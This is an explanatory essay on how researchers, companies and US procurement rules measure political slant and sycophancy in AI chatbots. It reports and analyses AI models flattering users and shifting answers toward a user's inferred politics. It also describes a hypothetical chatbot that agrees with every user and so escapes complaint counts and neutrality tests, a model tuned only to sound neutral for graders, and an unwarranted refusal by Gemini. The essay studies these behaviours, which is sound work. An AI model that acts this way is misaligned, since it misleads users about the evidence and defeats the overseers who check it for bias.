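Some users are not misled when an AI system agrees with them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Many users had noticed ChatGPT's habit of opening with praise for the question. Others had tested ChatGPT by proposing a bad business idea to see whether it would object, pretending to be somebody else, rewording a question to suggest a different answer, or putting the same question to another chatbot.

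These tests are easiest when the user already knows an idea is bad. The users' examples are mostly about praise, business plans, health and technical questions, where mistakes may eventually become apparent. It is less clear whether the same people would notice one-sided evidence for a political view they held.

Noshin and colleagues' Reddit data can't establish that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, though Jiang and colleagues cite the study for that claim. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts mostly came from people who had something to say about it. They estimated that 9.46% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.96% was positive. These figures are rough because they come from counts of keywords and emotional words, and they don't describe ChatGPT's users in general.

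The comments show that people value agreement for different reasons. Some users compared ChatGPT's support to therapy and defended it as comfort for people who were isolated or distressed. They knew they were getting validation and wanted it. Another user believed ChatGPT's praise for a project and lost all motivation after learning that the praise was flattery. That person had wanted an accurate opinion and thought they had one. Both kinds of user might have given the responses a thumbs-up at the time.

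### A record that would separate the reasons

Varying the question and comparing raters' choices is a better way to detect bias than asking raters to explain their choices. Their explanations wouldn't be enough, because people are poor at detecting their own biases through introspection.

Suppose a developer records annotators' views on gun laws, and how sure they are of them, some time before the task. The annotators then read three equally well-written answers: one for stricter laws, one against them, and one that covers both sides. Fact-checkers have confirmed every statement in all three, so the one-sided answers are slanted only by what they leave out. The developer randomly assigns each annotator to choose the fairest answer, the most accurate answer, or the one they would most like to receive.

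Suppose supporters of stricter laws would like to receive the answer on their side. If other supporters call the balanced answer the fairest, enjoyment explains the preference better than perceived bias does. If they call the answer on their own side the fairest, they have mistaken agreement for neutrality. They may also call it the most accurate, although the facts in all three answers are correct. In that case, confidence in their own view probably explains at least part of their judgment of fairness. The developer would need to repeat the test with opponents of stricter laws to make sure that one answer wasn't simply better than the others.

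A developer could ask one of the three questions to a small random sample of ordinary users who press thumbs-up. It could then show some of them the same chatbot's answers to someone with the opposite opinion, and ask them to rate their own conversation again. If Maria's fairness rating fell after she read David's conversation, she had probably not realised that the chatbot was adapting to her. If her rating stayed the same, she may have decided that the chatbot was biased only when it talked to David.

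## Public surveys of political slant, and their use in oversight

A thumbs-up doesn't record whether a user thought an answer was fair, so some researchers have asked the public about slant directly. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who judged answers by 24 language models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. If people's ratings reflected only their own stance, left-leaning answers should have seemed neutral to Democrats.

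### How the survey worked

The models came from eight companies, and the topics included gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and transgender rights. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the researchers wanted answers like those an ordinary user would see, which the political quizzes in earlier studies don't produce. The researchers also asked respondents for other questions they would put to the models, and added some of them.

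Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* describes a survey in which respondents compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. Hiding the names was a sensible precaution, since DiGiuseppe and Robison had changed how biased ChatGPT seemed just by telling people about its training data and its maker. Respondents from both parties gave models from xAI the second-highest left-leaning scores, a result that is more convincing because the names were hidden. People judging by reputation would have been unlikely to rate these models so far left, since xAI's owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI.

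On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two models, where a negative number means a lean towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, with answers leaning left on 27 topics and neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with answers leaning left on six topics, right on three and neutral on 21.

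One answer about the death penalty, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was an argument for abolition on the grounds that executions allow no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents thought it leaned left. Its slant came at least partly from what it left out, so people can sometimes notice an omission. Having a second answer to compare it with may have made this omission easier to notice.

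### What each party saw

Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Republicans also thought the slant was stronger. Some of these perceived slants were probably very small, because Harrison reports that across all respondents the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

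*AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run of the survey, covering major models released by late summer 2025. This time xAI's Grok had the strongest left-leaning score, and Gemini was the only major model that didn't lean noticeably left. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did. Hall writes that Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost all the models, but they saw one in only three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party.

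### Asking the models to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The models then used more words such as "balance" and "complex", and respondents thought the answers were less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who had initially perceived more slant and who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

Respondents may have reacted to the cautious wording or to a change in the arguments. A Google model's neutral answer about the death penalty combined the two, acknowledging uncertainty and giving strong arguments for each side. In the headline experiments by Feroz and Kunst, milder wording alone did not increase readers' trust, which suggests that the arguments mattered more. But a developer who trained a model to look neutral in such a survey might get one that only calls issues "complex" more often.

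### Whether the result is only partisan perception

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reject the possibility that their respondents mistook plain facts for political slant. They note that members of both parties and independents saw slant on many topics, and that these topics tend to involve conflicts between values, which facts can't resolve.

The second reason applies better to the death penalty than to gun control or tariffs, where people also disagree about what a policy does. An answer that reported RAND's findings on child-access laws could look left-leaning to everyone and still be a fair summary of the research.

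Agreement between the parties is better evidence. To see how much one can learn from it, suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate four chatbots from −10 (strongly favours the left) to +10 (strongly favours the right).

| Chatbot | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Midpoint of the two | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −6 | −4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
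| C | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The midpoint between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of a chatbot's slant estimates what the two parties see in common, and the difference shows how much the rating depends on the rater's party. Suppose that raters' own political stance can only make an answer look more hostile to them than it is, as the hostile media effect would suggest. Democrats would then place the chatbot too far to the right, if they misplaced it at all, and Republicans too far to the left, so its actual slant would lie between the two ratings.

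Under that assumption, chatbot A leans left by between 2 and 6 points. Both parties have the direction right, but we can't tell from the ratings whether Democrats are underestimating the slant or Republicans are exaggerating it. The midpoint of −4 is correct only if both are equally far off. Chatbot B could be neutral or lean left by as much as 4 points, and chatbot C could lean slightly either way. The three models in which Democrats saw a left lean resemble A, and the other two are closer to B or C.

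The 4-point difference may not be entirely a perception gap. Republicans may know more of the conservative arguments on a topic, and so be more likely than Democrats to notice when an answer omits them. Part of the difference would then come from knowledge, and Republicans would be the better judges of that answer. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects to surveys of perceived bias because participants' existing beliefs distort their ratings. That is a good reason not to take one person's rating at face value, but a weaker reason to doubt a result that appears in both parties.

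Both parties could still make the same mistake. If everyone treats current policy as the neutral position, an answer that favours changing it will seem slanted to everyone. Comparing two chatbots avoids this problem, because a misplaced zero point shifts both scores equally. In the table, Democrats and Republicans agree that A is 2 points to the left of B. But Democrats place D to the left of A, while Republicans place it to the right. So a ranking of chatbots can depend on party when the partisan difference is larger for one chatbot than for another. In the real survey, both parties put xAI's models second, which is some reassurance.

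The survey is best read as evidence that many of these models leaned left by default in 2025, and that OpenAI's leaned further than Google's. How far they leaned is much less certain.

### Models released in 2026

Evidence about newer models comes mainly from audits of their answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation of six leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. According to the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides 47% of the time and only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, and it never gave only right-leaning arguments.

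OpenAI and Google are at the same ends of the ranking as in the first survey, so the general pattern seems to have lasted into mid-2026. But the Post's journalists classified the models' answers themselves instead of asking the public, so their results can't show whether Democrats still see the lean or whether the difference between the parties has grown.

Another audit suggests that a model's slant may not be a single quantity. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models three sets of political questions. When the models had no information about who was asking, all six leaned left. On 293 survey questions where the American parties differ most, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75–82% of the time. When the prompt contained a cue that the asker was on the right, the models moved right, and these shifts were eight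 times as large as shifts to the left.

The models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). The paper treats this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience rather than hold a fixed ideology. Part of the correlation may arise because a model that starts further left has more room to move right. Even so, because the models shift, a survey of default answers doesn't establish what a user like David gets once the chatbot knows his views.

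### What the US government asks of models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy. Its principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

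This definition depends heavily on what the developer intended. If annotators who mostly favour gun control teach a model to favour it too, nobody has necessarily encoded that judgement on purpose, and the developer might not even know about it.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its memo repeats the definition without the DEI example. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. Agencies must ask the vendor for its usage policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a channel for users' complaints. They may also ask how the vendor tested for bias and what it found. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

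The memo contains no test of its own and no threshold for how much slant is too much. Merve Hickok (2026) objects on the legal site Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and that its scrutiny of existing contracts is weak.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into a standard contract clause. The March draft banned "ideological" content without giving a standard for recognising it, and let the government run tests without disclosing them, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. A June revision would require contractors to ensure that a model complied, where the earlier draft had asked only for commercial efforts, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. Will's (2026) *Revised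 GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft.

The final version of the GSA clause is much milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgements and requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

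The order and the memo are both still in effect. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for applying both and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The budget office's memo will expire in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Vendors and officials each judge neutrality with their own tests, and government users judge it when they submit complaints. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". She worries that an administration could use the phrase to exclude whatever it dislikes (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). An official could also sincerely misjudge a model, and the rules have no step for checking whether a complaint reflects the model or the person complaining.

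### The case for letting the public judge

A survey like that of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall at least includes judges from both parties and records each judge's party. A complaints inbox receives reports only from people annoyed enough to write, and each report is about the writer's own conversation.

Somebody has to decide what counts as neutral on contested questions of value, and Hall's main argument is that it would not be legitimate for the government or a few technology executives to do so. He also objects to companies using their own models to grade those models' answers for bias. The public is unlikely to trust such grades, and Hall's team found that models' judgements of slant often differ from people's.

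The disagreement between people and the model grader shows that a company can't use a model's grades to predict how the public will see an answer, which matters if the company wants public trust. It doesn't by itself show whose ratings are wrong, because if people's ratings contain a perception gap, even a perfectly accurate grader would differ from them.

The public also seems to detect real slant. Respondents, the Post's journalists and the audit with three sets of questions all found a left lean, using different methods. The researcher David Rozado likewise told a Hoover Institution conference that many popular models consistently express left-of-centre views and tend to cite left-leaning figures more often than right-wing ones. Experts can share a political outlook, but Democrats, Republicans and several kinds of test are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction of the slant.

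The three researchers told Fox Business that asking users about slant is also more informative than counting their "likes". A developer who asked about slant separately could train a model to be less slanted without training it to be more pleasing.

However, an answer that people consider neutral may not be true. Hall accepts this, and Harrison reports that his team plans to study questions with clear factual answers, where he thinks even a "just the facts" tone might look like bias. Google's Gemini had the opposite problem in February 2024, when it declined to tell a user whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. A developer who relied only on perceived slant could not tell when a model should take a side. The survey is therefore most useful for the kind of question its authors chose, and least useful where one party rejects good evidence.

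### A model that nobody complains about

A different problem arises when a model adapts to each user. Suppose 1,000 employees of an agency ask a chatbot about gun laws, and half share Maria's views while half share David's. Suppose 20% of people complain about an answer that opposes their view, 5% about a balanced answer and 1% about an answer that agrees with them. These figures are invented, but experiments with news audiences and chatbots suggest this order.

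| Chatbot | Complaints from people like Maria | Complaints from people like David | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues for stricter laws | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Always covers both sides | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Argues for whatever the user believes | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An agency that counted complaints would choose the third chatbot, which gives everyone a one-sided answer. Balancing the complaints by party wouldn't help, because the third chatbot gets few from either. The chatbot would do just as well if the agency instead asked every employee to rate the fairness of their own conversation.

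A survey of default answers wouldn't catch the third chatbot either. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked the models questions that did not reveal a user's politics, and people other than the intended user judged every answer. Without a user's politics to agree with, the third chatbot might well give a balanced answer. It could do equally well on a government test whose questions didn't include a political identity.

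The federal rules may not forbid such a chatbot. They let developers include partisan judgements that the user prompts, and the GSA tests for ideological content that is "unsolicited". If Maria asks for the best arguments for gun control, she has solicited them. If she mentions her opinion and then asks what the research found, it is much less clear that she has solicited a one-sided answer, and the rules' wording doesn't settle this. A developer could also say it never *intended* the model to take sides, because the model learned from users' ratings to agree with them.

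Hall thinks people don't want a chatbot that flatters their politics. In his team's results, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, even those slanted their own way. If people behave the same way in ordinary conversations, such a chatbot should lose users to a balanced one.

There are two reasons to doubt it. First, Hall's post doesn't make clear whether "unslanted" means that respondents as a whole saw no slant in an answer, or that the person rating its quality saw none. If it means the latter, a Democrat who mistook an agreeable answer for a neutral one would count as preferring neutrality. Second, respondents saw two answers side by side, which could reveal a slant they would have missed in either answer alone. Maria sees only her own conversation, and in the experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, people in her position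 thought the chatbot that validated them was unbiased.

Users might also openly choose a partisan chatbot. Hall sees some merit in companies offering models with different political views, since no company would then be dictating values to everyone, but he worries about echo chambers. Someone who picks a conservative chatbot at least knows it is conservative, much as a newspaper's readers usually know its politics. Maria may not know her chatbot is slanted if it works out her views and adjusts to them while appearing impartial.

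A public survey could still catch a chatbot like Maria's if researchers changed the procedure. They would let people with known views talk to a model, then show each conversation to judges from both parties who hadn't taken part in it. David would see the one-sided case for gun control that Maria thought was fair, and Maria would see the answers David got. If judges from both parties agreed that the model leaned left with Maria and right with David, the survey would show that it was slanted with both of them, even though its average slant would be close to zero.

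## Ways to measure bias without relying on one person's impression

Researchers can catch a chatbot that agrees with everyone by showing Maria's and David's conversations to judges from both parties. They can also compare its answers to the two of them directly, or combine many people's ratings so that the raters' views cancel out. These methods don't depend on how fair one answer seems to one user, but they need some other standard of fairness.

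### Mirrored prompts

In a mirrored test, researchers ask a model to do the same task for both sides of an issue, then compare the results. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, finding research that supports a position and telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of responses, and would give a low score to a pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

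In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences don't mean much, partly because Anthropic ran some models with their usual standing instructions and others without, which can noticeably change the result. Anthropic still uses the test, and according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The newer model was more even-handed when telling funny stories with a political point and when trying to persuade the user.

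Having a grader read both answers removes one cause of the perception gap. Maria sees only her own answer, so she may not notice the arguments it leaves out. The grader can compare it with David's answer and see what is missing.

But a model can serve both sides equally well on request and still lean to one side when nobody asks it to argue for either. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, yet Americans surveyed in 2025 gave models from its maker, xAI, the second-highest left-leaning scores, after OpenAI's. The survey questions didn't ask for a particular side, so they were better suited to revealing a default lean.

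OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of a question on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for example, one version complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 checks each response for five faults:

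- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to answer without good reason

The bias score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

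OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how biased the model is when someone asks about gun laws.

Other researchers have extended the mirrored test to subtler differences and to other languages. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks for both praise and criticism of each. It scores tone separately from helpfulness, so a model that helped both sides but wrote more warmly about one would not get full marks. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's criteria to prompts in several languages and finds that a model's neutrality varies by language, so a good score in English doesn't guarantee neutrality in another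 language.

### Changing only the user

Researchers can test for sycophancy by keeping the question the same and changing only who seems to be asking. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues did this by giving models both sides of the same personal conflict.

The rate of clearing both parties averaged 48% but varied widely between models. That figure comes from a version of the test in which models could give only a one-word verdict. Cheng and colleagues also let the models reply freely and checked whether they accepted each party's framing of the conflict without questioning it.

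| Model | Cleared both parties | Accepted both parties' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 80% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% | 76% |

In its free replies, which are closer to what users read, GPT-5 accepted both framings more often than GPT-4o did. Judged by its verdicts alone, GPT-5 seems fairly resistant to flattery.

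Nobody has to decide who was right to score this test, so a rater's sympathies are unlikely to affect the score. However, GPT-4o wrote the second version of each story, and it may have left out facts that made the wrongdoer look bad. If Maria doesn't mention that she shouted, and her sister doesn't mention that she lied, a model could reasonably accept each account. Both sisters would still think an impartial judge had cleared them, but the model would have done so by accepting incomplete accounts as much as by flattering them.

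A swap also can't detect a bias that stays the same whoever is asking. A model that always sided with husbands against their wives would pass, because it would never tell both spouses they were in the right.

Researchers can use political questions to measure sycophancy and slant together. They could ask a chatbot about gun laws once with Maria's opinion in the prompt and once with David's, then score each answer from −10 (entirely for stricter laws) to +10 (entirely against them). If the chatbot scores −7 with Maria and +3 with David, the 10-point difference measures how far it adapts to the user, and the average, −2, measures the slant that remains.

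Separating these two quantities may also resolve an apparent contradiction. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled models further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones. The audit of sycophancy towards the "inferred auditor" found that models shifted much further for someone on the right. Both findings could be true of a model that starts at −3, moves to −5 for a liberal and moves to +1 for a conservative. It shifts twice as far for the conservative but ends up closer to the middle.

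### Answers that both sides accept

Developers who want to keep human raters can look for answers that people on opposing sides both consider fair. This is called *bridging*, and its best-known use is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A note that only one side likes usually won't appear publicly, however many people on that side rate it highly.

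In its basic form, the algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit the pattern of ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. If a note's ratings come mainly from people who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for them. X then decides whether to show the note based on what remains, which is its general helpfulness.

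A developer could apply the same idea to the annotator pool in which 70% favour stricter gun laws and 30% oppose them. The percentages of people who call each answer fair are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Plain average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For stricter laws | 90% | 20% | 69% | 55% |
| Against stricter laws | 20% | 90% | 41% | 55% |
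| Covers both sides | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

By the plain average, the answer for stricter laws wins because the pool has more supporters than opponents. For the bridging score, supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1. The answer for stricter laws has a general score of 55 and a viewpoint of 35. This matches its ratings of 90 from supporters (55 + 35) and 20 from opponents (55 − 35). The balanced answer has a general score of 65 and a viewpoint of 0, so it wins on the bridging score.

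This works only if zero on the viewpoint scale lies halfway between the two camps. If zero is the average rater's viewpoint instead, supporters are at +0.6 and opponents are at −1.4. The answer favouring stricter laws then has a general score of 69, because 69 + 0.6 × 35 = 90 and 69 − 1.4 × 35 = 20. This score is the same as the plain average, so the majority's favourite wins.

Both versions fit the ratings perfectly. Community Notes chooses between such solutions by penalising large numbers, which can shift the zero point towards the majority when most raters share a view. A developer who knows the annotators' views can avoid this by setting the zero point halfway between the two sides.

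Bridging also needs people from both camps to rate the same answer. Thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users don't provide this, because the only person who rates a conversation is usually the user who had it.

### Recording each rater's stance

If a developer asks annotators about their views before they start, the reward model can include a term for how well an answer agrees with the annotator's views. In the 70/30 pool described earlier, a reward model that ignored those views scored the answer for stricter laws 0.37 higher than the answer against them. With the agreement term, a model fitted to the same choices rates the two answers as equally good. The developer can then leave out the term when scoring answers for training, which removes the slant towards the majority.

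Annotators don't have to be evenly split between the two sides, but both sides have to be represented. If every annotator favoured stricter laws, a win rate of 73% could mean either that they preferred agreement or that the answer was better, and no calculation could separate the two. The same correction could remove the reward for agreeing with users, but the developer would need to know users' political opinions, which many people wouldn't want a company to record.

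An overall average can hide differences between groups, as Feroz and Kunst's second headline experiment shows. Participants rated how biased each headline was against their own side on a scale from 0 to 6. Reframing the headlines reduced perceived bias by 0.16 points on average, but it fell by 0.34 points among conservatives and did not change reliably among liberals. Readers' familiarity with the topic also mattered. Reframing raised trust in a headline by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, whereas people who were one standard deviation more familiar with the topic trusted a headline 0.89 points more.

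A statistical correction removes any knowledge behind a rater's stance along with the bias. To see how much of each there is, a developer could slant some answers deliberately by deleting two of the three main arguments on one side. If David notices the missing arguments and Maria doesn't, he is the better judge of that answer, and the developer shouldn't average their ratings. Testing deletions from each side would show whether David notices missing arguments in general or only when they support his own side.

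### AI models as judges

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade answers, since a model can read thousands of them and apply the same instructions to each. In Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on about 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on about 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Consistency is useful, but graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

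Where the two grading models disagreed, they seem to have applied different standards of fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude marked such pairs as failures because that response hadn't done what the user asked. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model did the grading. A developer who used the more lenient grader could reward answers that merely sound neutral.

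*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of news. The models read the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 articles and placed each on a seven-point scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3). On average, they placed articles 0.26 points further left than the reference labels did, and they often classed neutral articles as left-leaning. Random guessing would get about 14% right, while the models identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.1% of far-right ones, which they frequently mistook for moderate.

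On political questionnaires, nearly all of these models gave left-wing, socially liberal answers. A person with those views would be more likely to make the opposite mistake and see a left-leaning article as neutral. The models' economic views also didn't predict their errors on economic news, though those views varied so little that a link would be hard to find. AI judges may therefore have a bias that differs from the human perception gap. If so, a developer can't correct it by adjusting for the model's politics.

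The reference labels are open to question because they come from companies that rate the media, and they mostly describe a news outlet as a whole. An outlet labeled neutral can still publish a left-leaning article, and a model that correctly rated that article as left-leaning would get a lower score.

AI models are also unreliable at predicting what people will see as biased. After the wording was softened in Feroz and Kunst's first experiment, perceived bias fell by 0.44 points among readers simulated by o3-mini, the OpenAI model that had made the edits. Among real Republicans it fell by 0.09, which could easily be chance. After the deeper changes in the second experiment, it fell by 0.96 points among simulated conservatives and 0.34 among real ones. Five other models also overestimated the effect of the softer wording, so the problem wasn't only that o3-mini rated its own edits too favorably.

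The models may still have judged the headlines correctly. When 100 other Republicans saw both versions side by side, they rated the softened ones as slightly less biased (59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1). An AI judge may pick up real differences that readers miss when they see only one version. But developers still have to ask the public to learn whether people will find an answer fair.

AI judges are easier to check when they answer narrow questions. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a reply validated the user, avoided clear advice or accepted the user's framing, and its answers matched the majority of three experts at least 83% of the time. OpenAI's grader has to list the problems it finds before it gives a score. People from both parties could dispute particular items on such a list, which is harder to do with a single number.

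### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to decide beforehand what counts as neutral. Mirrored prompts assume that both sides should get the same treatment, and bridging assumes that a fair answer is one both sides accept. A grader with written criteria applies the standards of whoever wrote them.

Equal treatment fails as a measure of bias when the evidence favours one side. Suppose a researcher asks a model for research supporting child-access-prevention laws, and then for research suggesting they don't work. An accurate model would describe strong evidence in its first answer, since these laws have RAND's highest evidence rating. Its second answer would be shorter and would warn that the evidence points the other way. Anthropic's criteria include similar depth and strength of evidence in both answers, so a grader who applied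 them literally would mark the model down. To get full marks, the model would have to leave out good studies on one side or overstate weak ones on the other.

Bridging could also favour the wrong answer here. If opponents of the law reject the accurate summary, a vague one that both sides accept may score higher.

One reply is to require equal treatment only where it makes sense. A model can write equally good essays for and against gun control, or equally funny jokes about both parties, without saying anything false. Similarly, OpenAI's definitions don't count factual disagreement as dismissing the user's view, and they penalise one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and Maria and David may disagree about that too.

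Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by building cases that really are alike. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and changes the countries involved. If the law is the same in both cases, a different analysis needs some other justification. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Even a one-sided rejection could be reasonable if the scenario describes something only one of the countries would plausibly do.

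Another solution is to require equal accuracy instead of equal content. *Polistemics* (2026) scores how well models convey political information, including whether they are faithful to it and suitably cautious, and compares the scores between parties. In the basic version of the test, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%, but the gaps grew when the information was incomplete, vague or contradictory. Across versions, the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated party was 4.7 percentage points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. These gaps came mostly from errors of faithfulness and calibration, and very little from biased wording.

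By this standard, a model can report strong evidence for a gun law and weak evidence against it without being biased, as long as it is equally accurate about both. Applying the standard requires a trustworthy account of the evidence. It doesn't work for questions of value, which have no correct answer to compare the model's answer with.

Bridging can be useful at that point if the developer checks the facts first. Fact-checkers would remove any answer that misreports the research or leaves out an important finding. Annotators from both sides would then choose among the remaining answers, which might differ in wording or how they explain the values at stake. David could help choose the fairest way to present RAND's findings, but neither he nor Maria could choose to leave them out.
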